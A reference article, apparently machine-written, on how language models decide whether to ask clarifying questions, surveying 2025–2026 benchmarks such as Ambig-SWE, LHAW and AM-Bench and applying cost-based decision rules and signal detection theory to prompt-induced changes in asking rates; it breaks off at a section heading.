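# Instability of clarification-seeking in language models under changed prompts, rewards and deployment settings

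## What counts as asking for clarification and how it is counted

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks the user, before acting or instead of acting, to get information it needs to do what the user wants. People seldom tell a model everything it needs to answer a question, write code or carry out a long task on a computer. How often the model asks depends heavily on its instructions, its training and the software around it, so the frequency can change a great deal while the request stays word for word the same.

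*LHAW* (2026), by Pu, Lee and colleagues, tests how models respond to tasks with information removed. One example is "List top customers", which doesn't specify whether "top" means by revenue or by number of orders. A model can return ten names ranked by revenue without mentioning the choice, return the same names with a line explaining that it took "top" to mean revenue, or ask which measure the user has in mind.

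Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, sorted the behaviour of three "deep research agents" into these same bins, which they label Unaware, Assume and Ask. (An agent is a model that works in steps with tools; these ones search the web and write long reports with citations.) They removed details from research questions and gave the agents no hint that anything was missing. On the questions with the most detail removed from one test set, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked in 18.1% of runs, stated an assumption in 7.6% and answered without doing either in 74.3%. DR Tulu, a small model trained for this kind of work, asked in 0.2%. "Silent guess" is a safer label than "Unaware", because a model could notice the gap, guess anyway and leave no sign of it.

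### What a request can leave out

A request is underspecified if it omits information the task needs or if it allows several readings. Researchers don't agree on whether one word should cover both. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes ambiguous and incomplete versions of the same tasks. In one original task, the user asks for a precise line count of a file. In the ambiguous version the user asks for a "suitable summary" of the file, and in the incomplete version the user names the file without saying what to produce. *AM-Bench* also makes a task's context (which data source is authoritative) and its constraints (which material the agent must not open) ambiguous or incomplete.

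*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "underspecified" more narrowly, for a request whose problem is clear but which lacks a fact about the case, such as a test result that a diagnosis depends on. Under that definition, the file task with no stated goal would probably count as ambiguous, because it is unclear what the user wants. The wider sense makes studies easier to compare, and many requests are both ambiguous and underspecified anyway. For example, "list top customers" gives no rule for ranking customers, so several lists could satisfy it.

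The difference between ambiguity and omission may still affect whether a model asks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are in the request, while nothing in the request signals an omission. Pu and colleagues report something closer to the reverse. When they replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, and the researchers suggest that deleting the detail may make the gap easier to notice. They compared removal methods on only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the question remains open.

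Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu, and compared each first query with the version the researcher eventually settled on. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final query contained something the first had left out. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked a limit on scope (a period, a place, a population), 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Three people is a very small sample, but the queries come from actual work.

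Short factual questions can also be underspecified. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) distinguishes questions missing a component that one of their words normally requires from questions containing an expression with more than one meaning or referent. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, list six sources of multiple readings, including time ("Who was the president?"), version ("Who played Annie?", with different actresses in 1982, 1999 and 2014) and identity ("Who is Ben Stone?", a name several characters share).

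The president question also shows why doubt about what the user wants differs from doubt about facts. A model may have the full list of presidents but not the year the user means. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, call doubt about a question's meaning denotational uncertainty and doubt about its answer epistemic uncertainty. Asking the user helps with the meaning but rarely with the answer, since that is what the user is trying to find out. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, therefore want a system to identify cases where the intent is unclear and the model has the knowledge to respond once the user clarifies it.

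Users know some facts that a model could also find itself. A patient can report a symptom that no model could look up, but an agent with access to the code could find which file needs changing, so asking the programmer takes up the user's time unnecessarily. A model in doubt about a fact can also refuse to answer or say "I don't know". Abstention covers every response that withholds a direct answer, including clarifying questions, so it can rise even if the model doesn't ask more questions.

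*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the interpretations a request permits from those a particular model can find. If a model has information about only one Ben Stone, the name is not ambiguous to it, so its failure to ask reflects a lack of information rather than a low tendency to ask.

### What the experiments change

Most experiments on asking for clarification keep the request fixed and change something else. The simplest thing to change is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. Pu and colleagues, for instance, appended a note that the user was very busy and should not be disturbed.

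Other experiments change how the model is trained. Preference training adjusts a model using judgments of which of two replies is better. In single-turn preference training, the judges don't see how the conversation continues, so they don't see how the user would have answered a clarifying question. Reinforcement learning is more general. The model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Su and Cardie suspect that models learn to leave uncertainty unexpressed when expressing it earns no reward, but they offer this as an interpretation and ran no training experiment.

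The harness is the software around a model that supplies context, tools and instructions and runs the model's actions. The same model can run in a chat window and in a coding product with different harnesses, and one of them may give it no convenient way to reach the user.

### Three ways to count a question

In free text, researchers usually have a second model, the judge, label each response, and the label depends on the judge's instructions. Suppose a reply lists ten customers by revenue and ends by asking whether the user would prefer a ranking by orders. Su and Cardie allow overlapping labels, so their judge should label this reply as both an answer and a clarifying question, which raises the asking rate. Wen and colleagues allow one label per response and require the question to come before or instead of a full answer, so their judge would most likely label the same reply Assume. Huang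 and colleagues, in AM-Bench, count any explicit request for information the task needs, even if the agent continues without waiting, but exclude optional follow-ups unrelated to the current task. Under the definition given at the start, the reply contains no clarifying question because the model had already acted.

Judges also make mistakes, which matter most where questions are rare. Su and Cardie's judge used the label "only answered" for replies that answer without refusing or asking. For GPT-4.1 on clear questions, with no supporting passages in the prompt, the judge found an answer in 99.5% of replies and no refusals or questions. "Only answered" should therefore also have applied to 99.5% of replies, but the judge applied it to 93.4%. The labels are inconsistent in about 6% of replies, while the asking rates under study were below 1% for seven of the ten models. The error may lie entirely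 in the "only answered" label, but a difference of one percentage point between two of those models is still weak evidence of a real difference.

Wen and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 192 responses and got a high Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). But at the rates they report, a sample of that size would contain well under twenty questions, so the kappa mostly reflects agreement about silent guesses and stated assumptions.

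A cleaner method is to give the agent a tool for asking and count the calls, since no judge has to decide whether a call took place. Pu and colleagues supply a tool named `ask_user` and report the share of runs in which the agent uses it. On their altered programming tasks, GPT-5.2 called it in 81% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in none. However, the count omits questions that the agent writes as ordinary text, and one call can contain several questions. Providing the tool also encourages the agent to ask, so a high rate may be far from how often the model asks without one.

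The result also depends on when counting stops. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested agents on software bugs and counted only questions asked in the first three turns, on the grounds that models rarely recover if they fail to engage early. But in a separate experiment where interaction was compulsory, they found that Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they could not find there. A three-turn limit could count a model that sensibly explores first as not asking.

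The third method is forced choice. In MT-InfoSeek, the test suite from *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, most problems come with a fixed list of unknown variables. At each turn the model either picks a variable and learns its value or commits to an answer. This lets Huang and colleagues define exactly when the model has enough information, which is when every assignment of values that fits the rules and the facts so far gives the same answer. Otherwise, the model has to ask again. The degree of underspecification, *k*, is the size of the smallest set of variables that would settle the answer whatever their values are. In their example, a swimming animal might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and separating all four takes three facts (gills, eggs, feathers), so *k* = 3.

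Forced choice removes the arguments over wording, but it also removes the social setting. The options show that asking is allowed and list what to ask about, and asking interrupts nobody. The format can therefore show whether a model recognises that it lacks something, but not whether the same model would say so in an ordinary conversation.

### Who answers the question

Hiring people to answer a model's questions across thousands of runs is expensive, so researchers often use a simulated user, a second language model that answers in their place. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave GPT-4o the complete bug report and had it answer only from that text and say when a detail was missing. Pu and colleagues' simulated user answered only questions about the information they had removed, and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgment.

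Simulated users are easier for agents to deal with than people are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. These simulators gave order numbers and other details at the outset, while a person might start with little more than a first name. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the model behind the simulated user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

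How much this bias distorts a count of questions depends on who writes the request. If the simulator writes it, as in the customer-service tasks, a talkative simulator supplies details that the model would otherwise have needed to ask about. If the researchers fix the request in advance, the model's first question comes before the simulator has produced any text, so the bias can affect only later questions and the benefit of asking.

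MT-InfoSeek and AM-Bench avoid simulated users. MT-InfoSeek uses rules to generate answers in its mathematics, logic and gene-regulation tasks, so a vague reply cannot cause a failure. AM-Bench provides no answers. Its researchers estimate what an answer would have been worth as (1 − *C*)·*J* + *C*·*F*, where *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *F* is the same system's average success with full information. The estimate is generous because it ignores any rule the agent broke before asking and assumes that the user supplies all the missing information.

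### Missed questions, unneeded questions and discrimination

The asking rate is the share of requests, turns or runs in which the model asks a clarifying question. A missed question is a case where the model should have asked but did not. An unneeded question is a case where it asked although the request was clear. The table below gives invented results for two models on 100 underspecified and 100 clear requests.

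| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified requests: asked | 90 | 50 |
| Underspecified requests: missed questions | 10 | 50 |
| Clear requests: unneeded questions | 10 | 50 |
| Clear requests: did not ask | 90 | 50 |
| Asking rate over all 200 requests | 50% | 50% |

Model A and Model B each ask for clarification on 100 of 200 requests. Model A asks mostly when something is missing, while Model B asks equally often whether or not anything is missing. They differ in discrimination, which is how well a model's asking separates underspecified requests from clear ones, regardless of how often it asks overall. A rough measure is the share of underspecified requests that draw a question minus the share of clear ones that do, which is 80 percentage points for Model A and zero for Model B.

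Real models can have similar overall asking rates but differ in which reports they ask about. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested agents under three prompts, the mildest of which only told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear. Under that prompt, DeepSeek-V2 asked for clarification on about 69% of underspecified bug reports and 30% of complete ones, while Llama 3.1 70B asked on about 43% and 46%. With equal numbers of each kind, the overall rates are roughly 50% and 45%, close enough to look like the same behaviour, even though whether Llama asked had no useful relation to whether the report was complete. Accuracy can mislead too, since Qwen 3 Coder scored 50% without ever asking.

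Zhang and Choi fix the asking rate so that it doesn't affect the comparison between systems. They let each system ask for clarification on a set percentage of inputs and test whether it asks where clarification helps.

All of this assumes a correct list of the requests that call for a question. A detail removed from a task may not be needed to complete it. Pu and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on their altered tasks and kept 285, of which they classed 121 as outcome-critical (the agent always failed), 94 as divergent (results varied) and 70 as benign (the agent reliably worked out what was missing). A model that asks no questions on those 70 has arguably missed nothing, but a count based only on what the researchers deleted would record 70 missed questions.

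A model can also discriminate well for the wrong reason. GPT-4o wrote the underspecified bug reports in Ambig-SWE by summarizing longer originals, leaving out much of the code and many of the error messages. A model that asked whenever a report was short would do well on that test without estimating what was missing. Length would then be a surface cue, meaning a feature of the request that can trigger a question by itself. Asking is anchored in uncertainty only if it depends causally on how unsure the model is about what the user wants.

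Suppose a developer adds one line to the system prompt, and Model A's asking rate on the same 200 requests falls from 50% to 5%. The requests lack the same information as before, so the asking rate doesn't depend only on what is missing. The model may be as unsure as before but have a higher asking threshold, meaning it has to be more unsure before it asks. Or its questions may never have had much to do with its uncertainty.

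## What theory says a change in asking can show

One argument that a model's questions have little to do with its uncertainty is that asking rates change greatly while the missing information stays fixed. On this view, if uncertainty drove the asking, the rate would stay fixed too.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on its premises. The premise about how uncertainty-driven asking would behave is false, because a sensible asker also weighs the downsides of asking. The premise that the missing information stays fixed is true of the request's wording, but a new system prompt can change how much the model still has to guess.

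### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a model can act on its best guess about what the user wants, and the guess is wrong with probability *p*. A wrong guess causes the user a loss *L*, such as an hour of wasted work, and a right guess causes none. Asking a question causes a loss *c* in time and interruption, and the answer removes all doubt. The expected loss is *pL* from acting immediately and *c* from asking, so the model should ask when *pL* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/*L*.

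The asking threshold is therefore *c*/*L*, and neither term depends on how unclear the request is. Take ten requests with *L* = 10 and raise the cost of a question from 1 to 3.5:

| Chance of a wrong guess | .02 | .05 | .08 | .12 | .15 | .20 | .30 | .40 | .50 | .60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 (threshold .10) | act | act | act | ask | ask | ask | ask | ask | ask | ask |
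| *c* = 3.5 (threshold .35) | act | act | act | act | act | act | act | ask | ask | ask |

The model goes from seven questions to three, although no probability in the top row has changed. Asking only three is also better for the user. At the higher penalty of 3.5 per question, seven questions would add up to 24.5 and the remaining wrong guesses would add 1.5 on average, for a total of 26. With three questions, the total is 19.7, of which 10.5 comes from the questions and an average of 9.2 from wrong guesses.

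A system prompt can change either *c* or *L*. Pu and colleagues' note describing the user as very busy raises *c*, and a prompt saying that mistakes are easy to undo lowers *L*. The resulting fall in the number of questions depends on how many requests lie between the old threshold and the new one, so it is a poor guide to how much *c* or *L* changed. If the seven riskiest requests had all had error probabilities between .12 and .34, the same rise in *c* would have eliminated all the questions.

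*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of the rule. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It then compares the value of the best action available now with the average value of the best action after each possible answer to a question. The difference is the question's value of information, and the model asks the best question only if that value exceeds *c*. In the simple case above, the value of information is *pL*, but in general it can be zero even when the model is very unsure. For example, if the ten customers with the highest revenue also have the most orders, and the order of the list doesn't matter, there is no point in asking what "top" means.

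The same researchers tested the rule on a guessing game in which a correct guess was worth 1 point for an animal and 10 for a medical diagnosis. With 0.01 points deducted per question, the rule earned 14.14 points, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. Using one threshold for both kinds of guess leads to too many questions about animals or too few about diagnoses. An asker that never changed its threshold would look sound under the argument from instability, but it would serve its users worse.

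Deployment affects these costs in less obvious ways. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that rely on one person to answer questions. A question about one task takes attention that another may need, but an agent with other work can continue while it waits. Answers can also be wrong, and a theorem in *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) implies that if this happens with probability *ε*, the threshold rises to *c*/*L* + *ε*. If 8% of answers are wrong and *c* = 1, the number of questions in the table falls from seven to five.

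If users catch every mistake afterwards and correcting one is less trouble than answering a question, asking is never worthwhile, however unsure the model is. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares a system that reasons this way with ordinary prompting and fine-tuning on ambiguous questions. When the simulated user could correct answers, this system asked fewer questions, while every other method running on the same Llama-3.1-8B asked more. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above low. The rule therefore shows how asking driven by uncertainty can change, but an ordinary model's asking rate may change for other reasons.

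Whether a question counts as missed also depends on the penalty for asking. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents *RegretBench*, a test that gives a dialogue 1 point for finding the user's intent, then subtracts an amount for each token the assistant writes and further penalties for useless questions. Whoever sets the per-token deduction therefore also decides which questions a model should have asked. In the table, the four questions dropped at *c* = 3.5 would count as missed only under the old value of *c*.

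### When the prompt changes what is uncertain

Suppose the request is "List top customers" and the system prompt adds that the sales team ranks accounts by revenue. The request is the same, but the addition removes most of the doubt about what it means. If a model asked for clarification before the addition and doesn't ask now, it has behaved as a model that asks when uncertain should. A prompt can also add doubt, for example by describing two separate customer databases.

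Many prompts are harder to classify. "Use your best judgment" could mean that the user dislikes interruptions, which raises *c*. It could also mean that any sensible ranking will do, so almost no guess would be wrong. A persona such as "You are an accounting assistant" may make the revenue reading more likely without mentioning customers.

An experiment therefore has to check that uncertainty stayed the same. One way is to remove the option of asking, give the model the same request many times under each prompt, and record which interpretation it chooses. If the asking rate changes with the prompt but the spread of interpretations doesn't, the premise of unchanged uncertainty holds for that prompt. If the spread changes as well, the experiment has changed the model's uncertainty along with its asking rate.

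### What people do when costs change

Whether people ask a clarifying question also depends on the downsides of their options. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) gave 125 people short scenarios, such as one in which a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. Participants could list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The scenario said that customers were either equally likely to want either kind or almost certain to want one particular kind. The menu had two or four drinks of each kind.

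With the long menu of eight drinks, people asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted (a coefficient of 1.58, with a 95% credible interval from 0.75 to 2.48). With the short menu of four, uncertainty made no credible difference to asking (−0.21, from −0.99 to 0.58). Instead, when people were unsure, they more often listed all four drinks, because that takes less effort than listing eight.

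The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is how far, on average, the best available answer falls short of the best answer under full knowledge. In their model, a list of the right kind of drink is worth 1, a list of the wrong kind is worth 0, and the full list is worth 1 minus the effort of giving it. They estimated that effort at 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one, and the chance that the customer wanted the less likely kind at 0.49 under high uncertainty and 0.17 under low. With the long menu and low uncertainty, the best answer is to list the likelier kind, and the expected regret is 0.17. Under high uncertainty, the full list becomes the best answer and the regret rises to 0.32. With the short menu, the full list is the best answer at both levels of uncertainty, so the regret stays at 0.11 and there is no reason for uncertainty to affect asking.

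The probability of asking is then a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of 3.6 × (expected regret − 0.18). This model predicted the data better than versions that left out effort or uncertainty, but it did not capture people's tendency to pick whichever kind of drink the scenario mentioned last. The 0.18 could represent the burden of asking a question, but Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary that burden.

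In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they were to ask or act when, for example, a friend wanted a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets (no, low or high uncertainty). Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 between no and low uncertainty, but by only 0.03 points between low and high. They were about 4.5 points higher when the possible mistake was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Under the rule, uncertainty-driven asking can level off in this way. A guess between two equally likely cabinets is wrong half the time and a guess among three is wrong two-thirds of the time, so any threshold below one-half favors asking in both cases.

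*Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* (Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence on the price of information itself. In the study, 370 Americans, and then another 364, judged which of two flickering boxes held more dots. They could then pay 5 or 20 points for a clearer look before a final judgment worth 100 points. In both groups, participants bought less information when it cost more and when they were more confident. Buying a second look is not the same as interrupting a person, but the structure matches the rule because confidence and price separately affect the same decision.

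The dogmatic participants in that study were at first about as confident and accurate as everyone else, but they sought information less often overall, and their seeking followed their confidence less closely. The first difference resembles a higher threshold for asking, and the second resembles asking that depends less on uncertainty. The same people showed both differences, so a drop in a model's asking rate could also have both causes.

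### Separating discrimination from willingness to ask

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, gives a way to measure the two separately. It treats each request as giving the model some amount of evidence that something is missing, and the model asks when the evidence passes a threshold. A hit is a question about an underspecified request, and a false alarm is an unneeded question. Discrimination is

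*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve: *z*(.5) = 0, *z*(.9) = 1.28 and *z*(.1) = −1.28. The theory's standard form assumes that the evidence for underspecified and clear requests forms two bell curves of equal width, and *d*′ is the distance between their peaks. The criterion, −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)], measures willingness to ask, and a higher value means fewer questions.

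Model A from the previous section, at 90% and 10%, has a *d*′ of 2.56, and Model B, at 50% and 50%, has a *d*′ of 0. In the real Ambig-SWE results under the mildest prompt, *d*′ is about 1.0 for DeepSeek-V2 and roughly 0 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Adding the line to Model A's system prompt cuts its questions from 100 to 10 on the same 200 requests. If only the threshold moved, *d*′ is still 2.56, and practically all ten questions should concern underspecified requests. If the model now asks at random, about five of the ten should concern clear requests.

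With so few questions, *d*′ can mislead. A false alarm rate of zero makes it infinite, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With that correction, Model A's *d*′ falls from 2.52 before the change to 1.32 after it, when the model has ten hits and no false alarms. The correction alone causes this drop of nearly half in measured discrimination.

When the two bell curves have unequal widths, *d*′ can also fall even though discrimination hasn't changed. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, airport screeners told to flag bags more readily had a lower *d*′, but a measure that allows for unequal widths didn't change significantly. A moderate fall in *d*′ after a prompt change is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped telling unclear requests from clear ones.

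Instructions can move people's criterion a long way without much effect on discrimination. Kloosterman, Kosciessa and colleagues (2020), in *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, had 16 people watch for a target shape in a stream of line patterns. Their average criterion was −0.13 when they were told to catch as many targets as possible and 0.73 when they were told to report only targets they were certain of. Each person's *d*′ was similar under both instructions.

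Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found something similar for refusals in 13 language models. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt. Prompts that stressed refusing made every model more inclined to refuse than prompts that stressed answering, while *d*′, which measures how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, changed less and did so less consistently. Prompts that stressed clarification raised the share of responses labelled as clarification from 32.3% to 47.4%. Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't calculate *d*′ for clarification, so those figures don't show whether the models asked the extra questions about requests that needed clarification.

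### Four explanations for the same drop

Several explanations fit a drop in asking on the same requests.

The model's threshold for asking, or criterion, may have moved, in which case the model still asks about the requests it is least sure of. Both prompting and training can move the threshold. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026; a different Dong and Hu) asked models whether it was wise to use a given tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. They pushed a model towards acting by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, then trained the original model to imitate the altered copy. In four models, the training moved the criterion with no significant change in discrimination.

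A shift in the criterion needn't reflect a judgment about consequences, though. Some of those models seemed cautious partly because they were biased toward the word "No", which the researchers found by reversing the wording so that "No" meant acting. A model could likewise avoid asking questions because it is biased toward replies that begin with an answer.

An instruction may have overridden the link between uncertainty and asking. A model that asks when uncertain in other settings may stop asking when told "never ask the user questions", however uncertain it is. A very high threshold could also produce no questions, but raising the stakes can distinguish the two explanations. The threshold is *c*/*L*, so it falls as the stakes *L* rise. A model that merely assigns a high *c* to questions should therefore still ask before deleting one of two similarly named databases, while a model under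 an override won't.

A model may decide whether to ask using only surface cues, such as a request's length or a word like "something", with the prompt changing how strongly those cues affect its decision. Such a model could still get a high *d*′ on the Ambig-SWE bug reports, because the underspecified ones are shorter.

An earlier version of the model may have asked when it was unsure, until later training, perhaps with a reward for immediate answers, removed the link between uncertainty and asking. This explanation concerns the model's training history, so it is compatible with the current model asking only in response to surface cues.

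### Tests that separate them

The most direct test is whether, after the change, the model still distinguishes cases that need a question from cases that don't. In *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, Testoni and Fernández (2024) built a system to ask when its uncertainty passed a set level, so its questions were known to track its uncertainty. Raising the level reduced the number of questions, by design. Even with few questions, asking when uncertain improved accuracy more than asking at random moments. When a separate module chose the moments instead, the results were almost the same as with random timing. Two systems that both occasionally ask reasonable-sounding questions can therefore differ in how much those questions help.

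If a stricter prompt only raises a model's threshold for asking, the requests it asks about under that prompt should also be a subset of those it asks about under a lenient one. In the ten-request example, the three requests it asks about under the strict prompt are among the seven it asks about under the lenient one. With so few requests, this would happen by chance 29% of the time. For Model A, which asked 100 questions before and 10 after, the chance is about 1 in 1,300. Models also vary from run to run, so a researcher needs repeated runs to tell whether a question outside the subset reflects a real change or noise. A model that relies on a surface cue can also pass this test. For example, if it first asks about every request under twenty words and then only about those under eight, the second set is a subset of the first.

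The subset prediction can also fail when a model's questions are driven by uncertainty. If a prompt makes some mistakes much more serious than others, for example by saying that payments are irreversible, such a model should start asking about payments while it drops other questions. The prediction holds only for prompts that change the stakes of all requests in the same proportion.

To rule out surface cues, a study has to show that, among requests that look alike, a model asks more often when it is more uncertain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design, although it studied doubt about facts. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to decline, which gave a measure of its confidence in each answer. The researchers then told it to answer only if its confidence exceeded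 a stated percentage and otherwise to choose an option described as seeking another model's advice. Raising the percentage made it decline more often, but the confidence measured beforehand still predicted which questions it declined. The effect of confidence was 1.09 in standardised units, compared with 1.03 for the instruction and 0.11 for the strongest feature of the questions' wording.

The order of measurement mattered because confidence measured while the instruction was in force already reflected the instruction. A study of clarifying questions that measures uncertainty only under the strict prompt could likewise wrongly conclude that the prompt made the model more certain.

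A moved threshold requires that asking never decreases as uncertainty grows and that it increases somewhere, but a graded increase isn't strictly necessary. The people in the cabinet experiment rated asking about equally likely under low and high uncertainty, and the models in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* responded to whether a tool would help but hardly to how much it would help.

Finally, changes that affect neither costs nor uncertainty, such as renaming the assistant or reordering unrelated instructions, should not alter the asking rate. If they do, something other than uncertainty and cost is influencing the model. Such instability is therefore much better evidence against anchoring than the effect of "the user is busy", but it still isn't decisive. The instruction that worked on GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence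 reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases, and with the best one Gemma declined every question when the required confidence was 100%. Under that wording, confidence predicted its choices too. The wording had affected whether the instruction worked, even though the link to confidence was available throughout.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| | Moved threshold | Override by instruction | Surface cues only | Link removed by training |
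|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination after the change | Survives | Disappears, and returns without the instruction | Survives only if the cue goes with missing information | Low under every prompt, higher in an earlier version |
| Strict questions a subset of lenient ones | Yes, if costs change evenly | Usually no questions to compare | Possibly | Only if a cue has taken over |
| Asking rises with uncertainty among similar-looking requests | Yes, under both prompts | Only without the instruction | No | Only in the earlier version |
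| Effect of changes irrelevant to cost and uncertainty | None | None, unless they weaken the instruction | Yes, if they alter the cue | Likely |

### Why instability cannot show "never"

If a model fails all of these tests, its asking doesn't depend on uncertainty in the settings tested. The claim that its asking was never anchored to uncertainty would also have to hold at every earlier stage of its training.

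Developers train a base model to predict text and then turn it into an assistant through post-training, often in several rounds. Suppose two assistants now ask clarifying questions whenever a request is short and at no other time. One learned this habit from the start. The other asked when it was unsure until a round of preference training rewarded immediate answers. Both give the same replies under every prompt, so no experiment on their present replies can distinguish their histories. A researcher would need the saved earlier versions, which developers sometimes release for open models but rarely for closed ones.

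*Represented but misread* (2026) gives some reason to expect such differences between stages. It compares base models with their post-trained versions on judgments about texts. When a prompt stated how common each answer was, the base models shifted their judgments only 6–51% as far as a benchmark calculation would, while two of the post-trained models shifted theirs further than the benchmark. If post-training can change how strongly a model's output reflects the information it has, it could also strengthen or weaken the link between a model's uncertainty and its asking for clarification.

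Retraining a model to ask clarifying questions would not show whether it had previously learned when to ask. If it distinguished underspecified requests from clear ones again after a few examples, it might be reusing an old link between underspecification and asking, or it might have learned quickly. Base models are also hard to test because they continue text and don't necessarily act as assistants, so one that asks no questions may just not be continuing the text as a conversation. A fairer test would set up a dialogue and compare the probability the model gives to a clarifying question after clear and underspecified versions of the same request.

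## Experiments that change the instructions or the persona

Anyone who can run a model can change its instructions, while few researchers can compare its stages of training. Ambig-SWE is the most useful experiment on instructions because it tests three of them on complete and incomplete versions of the same requests. For each instruction, it measures how often models fail to ask a needed question and how often they ask an unneeded one. Most studies of prompt wording don't measure both.

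### Three instructions for the same software issues

Vijayvargiya and colleagues began with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects. Human reviewers had already judged that each issue contained enough information to solve it. The researchers then had GPT-4o shorten each issue, instructing it to convey the general problem but omit the details a programmer would need to fix it. The shortened versions kept about 18% of the original words on average.

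To check that the missing details mattered, the researchers first required the models to ask questions, with GPT-4o playing the user. All six models then solved significantly more of the shortened issues than they did without asking, so an agent that didn't ask usually missed useful information. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the complete issues, DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

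The researchers then made questions optional. Each agent received either the complete or the shortened version of an issue, and one of three instructions. The Neutral instruction was to ask short questions if anything was unclear or a critical detail was missing, and otherwise to go ahead. The Moderate instruction was to check first for all key information, and to skip questions only when "absolutely sure". The Strong instruction added that success depended on having every relevant detail and that even minor ambiguities could matter, so the agent should skip questions only when "100% certain" that it needed none.

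Even the Neutral prompt substantially encourages asking. When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any, even about the shortened issues. The Strong prompt encourages asking further by raising the apparent loss from a wrong guess, which lowers the threshold *c*/*L*. A model that asks when its uncertainty exceeds this threshold should therefore ask at least as often under Strong as under Neutral.

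The table gives, in percent, the false positive rates (the share of complete issues where a model asked an unneeded question) and the false negative rates (the share of shortened issues where a model failed to ask a needed one).

| | Neutral: unneeded | Neutral: missed | Moderate: unneeded | Moderate: missed | Strong: unneeded | Strong: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 44 | 10 | 42 | 3 | 18 |
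| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 81 | 24 | 9 | 36 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0 | 97 | 2 | 90 | 6 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30 | 31 | 8 | 83 | 4 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 57 | 95 | 9 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report accuracy but not *d*′, which measures discrimination separately from willingness to ask. The *d*′ values below were calculated for this reference from the published rates.

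| *d*′ | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.56 | 1.48 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 1.6 to 2.0 | 2.05 | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | about 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.02 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.08 | −0.30 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Two cells contain a range because their published false positive rate is 0.00, and a rate of exactly zero makes *d*′ infinite. If each of the 500 issues appeared once per instruction, about 250 were complete, so a published rate of 0.00 could mean either no unneeded questions or one. The ends of each range correspond to these two counts, after the usual correction. With samples of that size, differences in *d*′ smaller than about 0.5 could easily be chance.

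### Four responses to encouragement

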